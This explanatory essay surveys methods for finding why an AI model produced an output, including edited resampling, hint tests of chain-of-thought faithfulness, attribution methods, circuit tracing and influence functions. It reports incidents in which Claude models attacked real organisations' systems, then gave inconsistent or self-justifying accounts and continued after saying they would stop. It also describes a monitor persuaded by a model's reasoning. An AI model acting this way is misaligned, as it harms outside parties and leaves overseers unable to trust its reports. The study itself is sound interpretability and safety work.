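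Both ways of running this test are legitimate. Keeping the first answer measures the leaflet's direct effect on the second, while starting again before the first answer measures its whole effect, including any influence that passed through the first answer. Starting again takes little more work for a chat, but for an agent that has taken 1,800 actions, it means repeating almost the whole run.

Anthropic's resampled transcripts had the same problem because they already contained harmful steps, so the company also ran full simulations in which models started from scratch. Across 150 runs of a security exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These results support the conclusion that the newer models behave better, and they don't depend on a history that another model wrote.

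### Simulated surroundings

The insurer's experiment needs only saved documents, because each run ends with one reply. An agent's re-run, however, will soon differ from the original run. If the agent looks up a page it didn't visit the first time, the transcript contains no response to return. In Anthropic's longer replays, a Claude model made up the responses.

That is a particular weakness for testing whether a model would behave differently if it knew its surroundings were real. In every full simulation run with a severely harmful action, the model in some way treated the situation as fake, which it was. An automated auditor, itself an AI model, had built the surroundings and was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably made the rates higher than in a fixed environment. Anthropic warns against taking the absolute figures at face value.

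Investigators can reduce the problem by using a copy of the real tool, such as a test version of the insurer's customer database. They can also stop each run at the first step that has no recorded response, although the run may then be too short to show whether the agent would have reversed its decision.

### Automated graders

Anthropic couldn't check by hand every output its AI graders classified. It trusts comparisons between versions more than the rates themselves, because a grader that makes the same mistakes on both versions distorts the comparison less. If the insurer's grader missed a tenth of the wrong deadlines, the measured rates would be about 83% and 3% instead of 92% and 3%, and the leaflet would still be the obvious cause.

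A grader that makes different mistakes in different versions can distort the comparison. An edit about real people could lead a model to write more cautiously while acting just as before, and a grader might score it better for its tone. Such effects can be large. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning, because the model's claims about a simulation had persuaded the monitor. A grader that needs to judge only what a model did should therefore see only the actions and their results.

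The measured rate also depends on the grading rule. Two of Anthropic's September experiments resampled Mythos 5 from the same action. In one, the unedited model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, and in the other it went ahead with the next step in about 77%. The first experiment followed the model for five turns and the second for one, and they counted different behaviour. Someone who compared an edited rate from one experiment with an unedited rate from the other would mistake this difference in method for an effect of the edit.

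Anthropic says it trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than it trusts resampling, because researchers have more experience with the first two. That ranking is questionable here, because accepting Mythos 5's written reasoning as accurate led to the claim that the company later withdrew.

### Models that nobody can run

These tests require access to the original model, which can be lost quickly. Kumari reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that the company later restored it for a limited group of approved organisations. AISI could run its October experiments because developers voluntarily agree to give it advanced models. Wijk and colleagues had no such access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

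A successor model is a poor substitute for the original snapshot. If the provider had retired the snapshot, the insurer could give the next model the same context and the old leaflet, but a correct answer might only mean that the new model handles conflicting documents better. The insurer should run its tests soon after the complaint, while the snapshot is still available.

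## Asking the model why it did it

The insurer could also ask the assistant why it wrote "30 days". This takes one message, and the assistant will almost certainly give a plausible reason, perhaps that it found the figure in a leaflet about claims. The edited runs suggest that this reason would be correct. But the assistant might have given an equally plausible reason if the leaflet had made no difference, and an investigator who hadn't done the edited runs couldn't tell whether the reason was correct.

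### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought is already in the context when the model produces its answer, so it can affect the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the reasoning and letting the model continue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. The effect on the answer varied widely between tasks, and where it was small, the written steps can't have mattered much. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research in which models settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning.

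An explanation requested after an answer can't have affected that answer. When an employee types "Why did you say 30 days?", the software adds her question to the conversation, and the model generates new text, as it would for any other question. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that this is a separate computation, and that nothing guarantees it uses whatever drove the original answer. The model could draw on the leaflet, which may still be in the context, or it could work out a plausible reason from the answer alone.

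When a model's output is sampled randomly, the reason it gives for an answer can differ from the actual cause. Suppose "60" was the more probable token, but the random draw picked "30". The conversation now contains "30" but no record of the draw. If the employee asks why, the model will probably offer a reason for a 30-day limit, even though a random number decided between 30 and 60.

Fluency isn't much reassurance that an explanation is correct either. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compiler settings when they could observe little of what determined the result. The models often chose settings that worked but gave coherent, incorrect explanations of why they worked.

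People have a similar problem. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own choices with general ideas about why anyone would choose something, so an outsider who guesses tends to give the same reasons. The insurer could try the same comparison by showing the conversation to a different model. If that model gave the same explanation as the assistant, the assistant's account would be no better than an outsider's guess.

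### The hint test

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually drove the output. Investigators rarely know those factors beforehand, so researchers test faithfulness by adding one themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours it.
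3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Young traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features influenced models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. When further training led a model to use hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

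Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, some released around the start of 2026. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, the grader used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. So rates from different hint tests can't be compared directly.

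Young's results also depended heavily on the grader. One grader was an AI judge that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of AI judges.

| What the hint claimed | Cases where the answer switched | Acknowledged, according to the AI judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
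| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The expert's opinion ranks second from bottom in one column and top in the other. A word search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then writes that it will check for itself and reaches her answer on other grounds. The AI judge might well mark that chain of thought as unfaithful. An investigator reading the insurer's logs would face the same choice if the assistant had mentioned the leaflet in passing.

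The hint may not have caused all of the switches. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model that is unsure of an answer may change it when any sentence is added to the prompt. Suppose 3% of runs would have switched to the hinted option anyway. Each kind of hint had 5,976 runs, so about 180 of its switches would be accidental. That is more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the top row but only about 6% of those in the bottom row. The model couldn't faithfully name a hint that hadn't influenced it, so accidental switches would make the top row look worse than it should. Running each question with a neutral sentence in place of the hint would show how common they are.

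The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just have been brief because they were instructed to select one answer. A company that saves only the replies its customers see will lose most of this evidence.

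*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can also be informative without naming the hint. Suppose the assistant had written, "The limit is 30 days and she is on day 20, so she has ten left." This would fail a hint test because it doesn't mention the leaflet. But the written "30" may still have led to the "ten" in the reply, and an engineer could check by changing the "30" and seeing whether the reply changes. If it did, the reasoning would correctly describe the later part of the process but leave out the beginning.

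### What a missing mention can mean

Eftekharizadeh tested the explanations that models give when asked afterwards. Three small open-weight models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Without the sentence, the models picked that option roughly 22% of the time. Adding it raised the share by 64 to 68 percentage points, too much for accidental switches to explain. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models in a second message why they had chosen their answers. The three models' explanations attributed the choice to the expert in 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases. Explanations were limited to 48 tokens, but a manual search of those not counted found hardly any missed mentions of the expert.

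Eftekharizadeh argues that the transcripts can't show that the models no longer had access to the real cause when they explained themselves. The computation behind the explanation may never have used the expert's opinion, or it may have used the opinion without naming it, for instance by choosing arguments that suited the expert's answer. Both would produce the same text, so reading more transcripts wouldn't help.

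A model can also mention an influence that did not decide its answer. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three models, mentioned the expert in 3.1% of the cases where it had followed the advice and 16.7% of the cases where it had rejected it. When this model mentioned the expert, the advice was therefore less likely to have decided its answer.

Eftekharizadeh therefore asks for evidence from inside the model. When researchers change some internal numbers and the explanation changes, they have to compare the result with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about which option the expert named, because almost any disturbance might change the explanation. In one test, copying internal numbers from the answering run into the explaining run shifted a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying numbers from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option shifted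 it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the copying itself and isn't evidence that the explanation depends on what drove the answer.

None of the methods tried on the three models passed its control. A smaller fourth model passed one test, but the change to its internal numbers was roughly three to twelve times larger than the changes in the controls, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these methods haven't established that explanations have access to the real cause in these models, not that they lack it. The models were also tiny by current standards, but the argument about transcripts applies to a model of any size.

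### Anthropic's change of mind

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, was Anthropic's first account of the incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, and it relied on transcripts. It reported that the prompts had told the models they had no internet access, so the models held a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in how the model tends to behave.

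The models' own reasoning seemed to support this. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious package would not be okay on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections and the systems' date was in 2026. When strangers' security scanners installed the package, it described them as actors following a script.

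In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief because it rested only on what Claude had said. By then, Anthropic had also tested the models' statements directly.

One test used the text that Mythos 5's tools had returned during the incident, such as web pages and error messages. Anthropic showed each piece by itself to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only three pieces, or about 1%, to be real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

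The gap is striking, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the original run, because the fresh copies were answering a direct question and hadn't read a prompt stating that there was no internet access. Anyone told that would read the same web page differently. It would also help to know how often a fresh copy calls a simulated page real. In a similar check, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a separate session, flagged errors in all 13 of its solutions that people had confirmed to be illogical. This suggests that it could recognise mistakes it hadn't admitted while making them, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, which weakens that evidence.

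Better evidence comes from how Mythos 5's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but by its 250th action only about 15% did. Neither the misleading prompt nor the evidence can explain this fall, because the prompt stayed the same and the model had seen more signs of the real internet by then.

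The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told the reply was a private note that the operators wouldn't see. A report of a settled belief shouldn't change like this. It's less clear which figure is closer to the truth, because the offer of privacy may itself suggest there is something to confess.

Changing the question from "What's going on?" to "Are you connected to the real internet?" also often changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, claimed in 75% of answers that it was authorised. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that it did not cover them. The concession is probably a new judgement prompted by the question rather than a memory of earlier doubts, because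 in re-runs of key moments from the incident, the model questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of cases it took back the admission and claimed to be certain that nothing was real, and in only 7% did it stop or scale down its actions. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged, although it had seen no new evidence. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. Mythos 5 may instead have had no settled estimate, and produced a new one each time it was asked.

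Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it didn't replace its July claim with the opposite claim. Tools that read the model's internal activity showed only weak signs of unspoken doubt. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The July claim was that Mythos 5 believed the internet was simulated and attacked for this reason. The follow-up questions undermine the claim that it held this belief, but provide little information about whether the belief led to the attack. The re-runs tested that by changing the evidence available to the model.

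### Why investigators still read the reasoning

The other incidents partly support Anthropic's preference for chains of thought and follow-up answers over its other methods. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company taking part in the exercise. In the edited runs, the model responded to evidence that access was forbidden but not to further evidence that the company was real, which fits what it wrote.

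The internal research model's statements also matched its behaviour at an important point. Its answers began to acknowledge that the target was a real outside system at about the time it recognised the company's name and stopped. But when Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300, and in 210 of those cases it then continued with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

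Even Mythos 5's reasoning was useful for predicting harm, because in Anthropic's full simulations severe harm always came with reasoning that treated the situation as fake. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which did less harm, also reached that conclusion less often. A monitor could use this pattern whether or not the stated belief caused the action. If a tendency to finish the task regardless of the consequences produced both the attack and the claim that the situation was fake, the claim would still be a warning sign. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who similarly argue that chains of thought can remain very informative for monitoring even when they aren't faithful.

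A stated reason for a single output is useful mainly because somebody can test it. If the insurer's assistant replies that it took the figure from the leaflet, the 45-day edit supports that explanation, whereas the edit would be evidence against a reply that 30 days is the usual limit in the industry. An engineer should ask the question many times and in several wordings, because each reply is only one sample of those the assistant could give. The engineer should also avoid leading questions, since an assistant that had never used the old leaflet would probably still answer yes to "Did the old leaflet confuse you?"

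## Looking for causes inside the model and in its training

Edited runs can show that the leaflet caused the wrong deadline without showing how the model got from the leaflet to "30". The insurer's provider has the weights, so its engineers can also examine the model's calculation. They can try to trace the score for "30" to particular words in the context, or the model's habits to particular parts of its training.

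### Scores for parts of the input

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a number, which is supposed to show how much that part contributed to the output. The parts may be the words of a message, the pixels of a picture or the entries on a loan application. Many popular methods satisfy a condition called completeness. It requires the numbers to add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline, such as a blank message:

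$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the number for part $j$, $f(x)$ is the output for the actual input, and $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is the average output for the baseline.

Suppose the insurer uses a small model to estimate the probability that a message is a complaint, and a customer writes "not happy". An engineer tries every combination of the two words:

| Words in the message | Probability of a complaint |
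|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "happy" | 0.1 |
| "not happy" | 0.9 |

Completeness requires the two numbers to add up to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, adds the words in every possible order and averages each word's effect across those orders. Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.8 if it comes second, so its number is 0.5. Adding "happy" lowers the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its number is 0.2, and the two numbers add up to 0.7.

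An investigator would probably want to know the effect of deleting each word. Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.8, and deleting "happy" lowers it by 0.5. These effects add up to 1.3, so no complete method can report both. SHAP instead gives "happy" a modest positive number, which matches neither the effect of deleting it nor the effect of sending it alone.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

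*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the number it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from the baseline to the actual input and adds up how sensitive the output is to each part along the way.

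Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, using only her income. The model gives 0.4 for a typical income, which serves as the baseline, and 0.6 for this applicant's income. Any complete method must assign her income the difference, 0.2. But the probability might rise steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 and keep rising, or it might climb to 0.8 between the two incomes and then fall, passing through 0.6 at hers. A slightly higher income would help her in the first case and hurt her in the second. Her income is assigned 0.2 in both cases because completeness depends only on the model's outputs at the two incomes, not on how the output changes near hers.

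Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any example and any two different ways the output might respond nearby, some pair of models will respond in those two ways but receive the same number. They assume only that the baseline includes some values further away and that the possible models include simple functions made of straight segments, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Someone who has only the number is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at predicting whether raising an input will raise the output, or whether the output depends on that input at all.

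Training may not produce such models in practice, so the researchers also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then compared the methods' attribution scores with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the example sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

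If the model is linear, all these methods still recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an input starts to change, is reliable for small enough changes. An investigator can also change the input many times and see how the model responds. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect at least 90% of cases in which small changes to the watermark altered the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

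Edited resampling applies the same approach to a language model. The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a leaflet, because it concerns inputs that can take many values and a leaflet is either present or absent. But the complaint example shows that a complete score can give the wrong answer in that case too. To find out what would have happened without the leaflet, the insurer should remove it and run the model again.

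*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the different criticism that many of these methods give weight to inputs with no statistical link to what the model is meant to predict. For example, a speech model might use a second microphone that records only background noise to clean up the sound from the first. The second recording contains no information about the speaker's words, but changing it would change the model's output. Its high score could mislead a scientist studying speech, but an investigator asking what affected the output would be right to include it.

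### Attribution graphs

Scores for words leave out every step between the input and the output. An attribution graph is an attempt to map those steps for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. The main difficulty is that one neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so a map of the neurons would mean little to a human reader. The researchers therefore work with a substitute:

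1. They train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. It has far more units than the original but uses few of them at a time. These units, called features, often correspond to something that people can name, such as Texas or the start of an acronym.
2. They run the prompt and record the differences between the substitute's numbers and the model's as "error nodes". They also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
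3. They calculate how much each feature adds to later ones by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.
4. They remove features and connections that make little difference to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group similar ones together.
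6. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute containing 30 million features. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". The graph contained one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model produced other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it produced "Sacramento".

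The last result is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step. A model that had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together would not be expected to name the capital of California. The insurer's provider could similarly try to find the features for the leaflet's 30-day limit and replace them with features for a 45-day limit.

Such successes are fairly rare. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model was doing.

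One reason is the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. They have no incoming connections, so tracing stops at any error node it reaches. Without the corrections these nodes supply, the substitute is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues' largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model on only half of their test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The corrected version always matches the model because the researchers add back whatever is missing, so the match isn't evidence that the substitute reaches the answer in the same way.

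Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. Suppose the insurer's search had returned both the outdated leaflet and the customer's current policy, and the provider wanted to know why the model took its figure from the leaflet. The answer depends partly on why attention carried information from the leaflet rather than the policy, which the graph does not explain. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied how a model abbreviates the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, probably because it affected the answer through the attention patterns.

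Even the follow-up tests need careful interpretation. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress a feature, they hold the model's earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that some effects in those layers agree with the graph. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed to agree.

*Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes free software that makes these graphs and has been tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Outside investigators can therefore use the method on some open-weight models, but they would need the provider's help to use it on a closed model.

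### Turning activations into words

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic mainly used two other tools to look inside its models. One was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has two language models. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second estimates the original activations from that description. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original.

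The descriptions are easy to read, but nothing in this training checks that they are true. The training does not penalize the first model for adding a false detail that the second can ignore. The first model can also fill gaps with details that usually go with the rest, as language models tend to do. Suppose it describes the insurer's assistant as "copying the limit from an out-of-date leaflet". The detail that the leaflet was out of date may come from the activations, or it may be a reasonable guess by the first model.

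The tool can still provide useful leads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents with other tools. An agent can follow up a suspicious description with an experiment, so the tool can help even if some descriptions are wrong.

The second tool, the template lens, is simpler. For each word, researchers average the activations that came just before it in a large collection of text. They then measure how closely the activations under investigation resemble that average. A strong match for "perhaps" might indicate uncertainty, but the tool scores only single words, so it can't show what the uncertainty was about.

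Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Mythos 5 had unstated doubts when it wrote that the internet was simulated. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in similar sentences (8.2%). Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had explicitly mentioned a simulation. For 44 of them, the autoencoder's descriptions contained signs that the environment was real, although the nearby text did not.

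These figures are suggestive, but "real" can mean several things. One description of a "real Stripe Checkout page" loading might only mean that the payment page was working. The autoencoder's first model might also have added its own judgement. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 had judged most of the same material to be real, so another language model might well do the same. It would help to know how often the descriptions call things real when Mythos 5 is working in an actual simulation.

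Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of them (about 4%), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was inventing a justification. Anthropic required this suggestion to appear on at least ten tokens in at least three of five descriptions, which reduces the risk of counting an accidental phrase. But an error that the autoencoder makes consistently would still be counted.

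Anthropic itself offers an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it was likely to continue its task afterwards. "Building a justification for continuing" could simply describe that text, whether or not the model was being honest.

For the internal research model, Anthropic also compared answers in which the model continued with answers in which it stopped. The justification signal appeared in ten of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but then continued. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model admitted that its target was real and stopped. This comparison needs many answers, because a signal that appears 5% of the time would be missing from a set of 15 about half the time. It also can't rule out the innocent explanation, because a model that stops has no argument for continuing to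 describe. A better comparison would use a model that correctly argues that its surroundings are simulated.

Anthropic therefore treats these results as inconclusive on their own, though it thinks they carry some more weight because the model's inconsistent answers to questions point the same way. Even a perfect description would show only that some information was present in the activations. To find out whether an unspoken doubt affected Mythos 5's actions, researchers would have to strengthen or remove the doubt and see whether the actions changed.

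### Several mechanisms for the same results

A proposed internal mechanism can pass intervention tests without being the only one that fits. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a network that compares four inputs. One engineer might say that it checks the first two inputs, separately checks the last two, and outputs "yes" if the two results agree.

A second engineer might instead say that step D computes the answer from all four inputs at once and the output copies it. Step A still exists in her description, but nothing depends on it.

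Geiger and colleagues show that the two descriptions are exact translations of each other, although they sound incompatible. The second engineer's D is "yes" when A and B agree, and the first engineer's B is "yes" when A and D agree. Suppose A is "yes" and B is "no", so D and the output are both "no". If the second engineer changes A to "no" and keeps D the same, the output doesn't change. In the first engineer's terms, she has changed both A and B, and they still disagree. Both engineers predict every experiment correctly because "change A and leave everything else alone" refers to a different physical change in each description.

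Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of ambiguity when they searched all the candidate explanations of small networks trained on simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under intervention.

To claim that a network runs a certain algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. In one experiment, their mappings passed the usual intervention tests perfectly on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, so the algorithm came from the mappings rather than the models.

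One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers already do this by looking for directions in the activations that correspond to concepts, as with the Texas features. This rules out the most extreme cases, but it assumes that models store information simply, which they may not always do. Geiger and colleagues suggest looking at generalisation and prediction instead. If a description of the insurer's model also predicts its answers to new questions about new documents, there is less reason to suspect that somebody fitted it to the original tests.

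Formal tests can also rule out poor explanations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* checked whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, confined it to a small part of the model and had no unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers built into a model by hand met these criteria well, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two accounts of the insurer's model predict the same results when the provider changes the leaflet, the prompt or the weights, the provider can use either one to fix the problem. I think this is right for repairs, but it helps much less with claims about what the model "believed" or "knew", because two accounts can make the same predictions while attributing different beliefs to the model.

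### Models built to be interpretable

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. She pointed out that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also thought that when many different models are about equally accurate, at least one is likely to be interpretable. Her examples were mostly models that make predictions from tables of data, such as those used in criminal justice, and it was much less clear how to apply her advice to a language model.

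*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs to build an inherently interpretable model, the eight-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can work on several positions at once rather than always writing one token after another.

Just before Steerling-8B scores the next token, it passes its internal numbers through a layer of concepts. The company built a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens of training text. The score for each token is then an exact sum:

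$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score for token $y$, $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that the concepts don't account for. For example, the score for "30" might be 2.8, made up of 1.9 from "insurance claims", 0.6 from "legal deadlines" and a remainder of 0.3. An engineer who switched off "legal deadlines" at this layer would know in advance that the score would fall to 2.2.

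Engineers can also measure the effect of a missing word more fairly in Steerling-8B than in most models, because its training included hidden tokens throughout. An ordinary model may behave oddly when a word is blanked out because it wasn't trained on such inputs.

Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In tests on models of different sizes, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly. The loss didn't grow with scale, while scores on their interpretability measures improved. These are a company's figures for its own product, using measures it chose, and the model's eight billion parameters are few by current standards. Still, the results suggest that interpretability needn't ruin a language model's performance.

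The exact sum covers only the last step. Steerling-8B still uses a large, ordinary network to decide how strongly each concept applies, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of that network. If "legal deadlines" contributed 0.6, the insurer would still need to find out whether the leaflet had activated that concept. A label can also be incomplete. In the paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so a reader would misunderstand the model's sums even though they were correct.

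Madsen and colleagues also argue against explaining ordinary models afterwards. Two models can perform equally well but work differently inside, so an explanation may depend on which one training happened to produce. *Signal or noise?* found this in networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but maps showing which parts of a recording mattered to each network had an average correlation of only 0.52.

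This is a serious problem for a doctor who wants to use such a map to learn about the heart. It matters less to an investigator who wants to know how the one model that wrote "30 days" works. The explanation isn't wrong just because another model would have reached the same answer differently, but that is a good reason not to assume the next snapshot will work the same way.

To address the problem, every training run of Steerling-8B uses the same concepts, the same blank token and the same kind of sum, so engineers can compare two runs in the same terms. The contributions could still differ, with one version relying on "insurance claims" where another relies on "legal deadlines".

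### Removing a training example

Steerling-8B can also retrieve training documents that resemble an output, but Madsen and colleagues are careful to call this similarity rather than causation. If the insurer's provider found a web page saying that customers have 30 days to claim, the model might have written the same thing without ever seeing it. The causal question is what the model would have done if its developer had removed the page and trained it again:

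$$\Delta_i = f(\theta_{-i}) - f(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the actual weights, $\theta_{-i}$ for the weights after training without example $i$, and $f$ for the output of interest, such as the probability of "30".

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. An influence function estimates the result from the existing weights instead:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

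Here $n$ is the number of training examples. $\nabla L_i$ is the direction of weight change that increases the error on example $i$ fastest, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that increases the output fastest. $H$ describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current weights, so $H^{-1}$ accounts for the fact that some weight changes raise that average more than others.

A toy model that predicts a deadline by averaging its training examples shows how the estimate works. If the examples are 60, 60, 60 and 20 days, it predicts 50 days. Without the 20, it would predict 60, so the true effect of removing that example is an increase of 10 days. For this model, the formula reduces to the original prediction minus the removed example, divided by the original number of examples, which gives (50 − 20) / 4 = 7.5 days. The estimate has the right sign but is too small. With 1,000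 examples instead of four, it would be almost exact.

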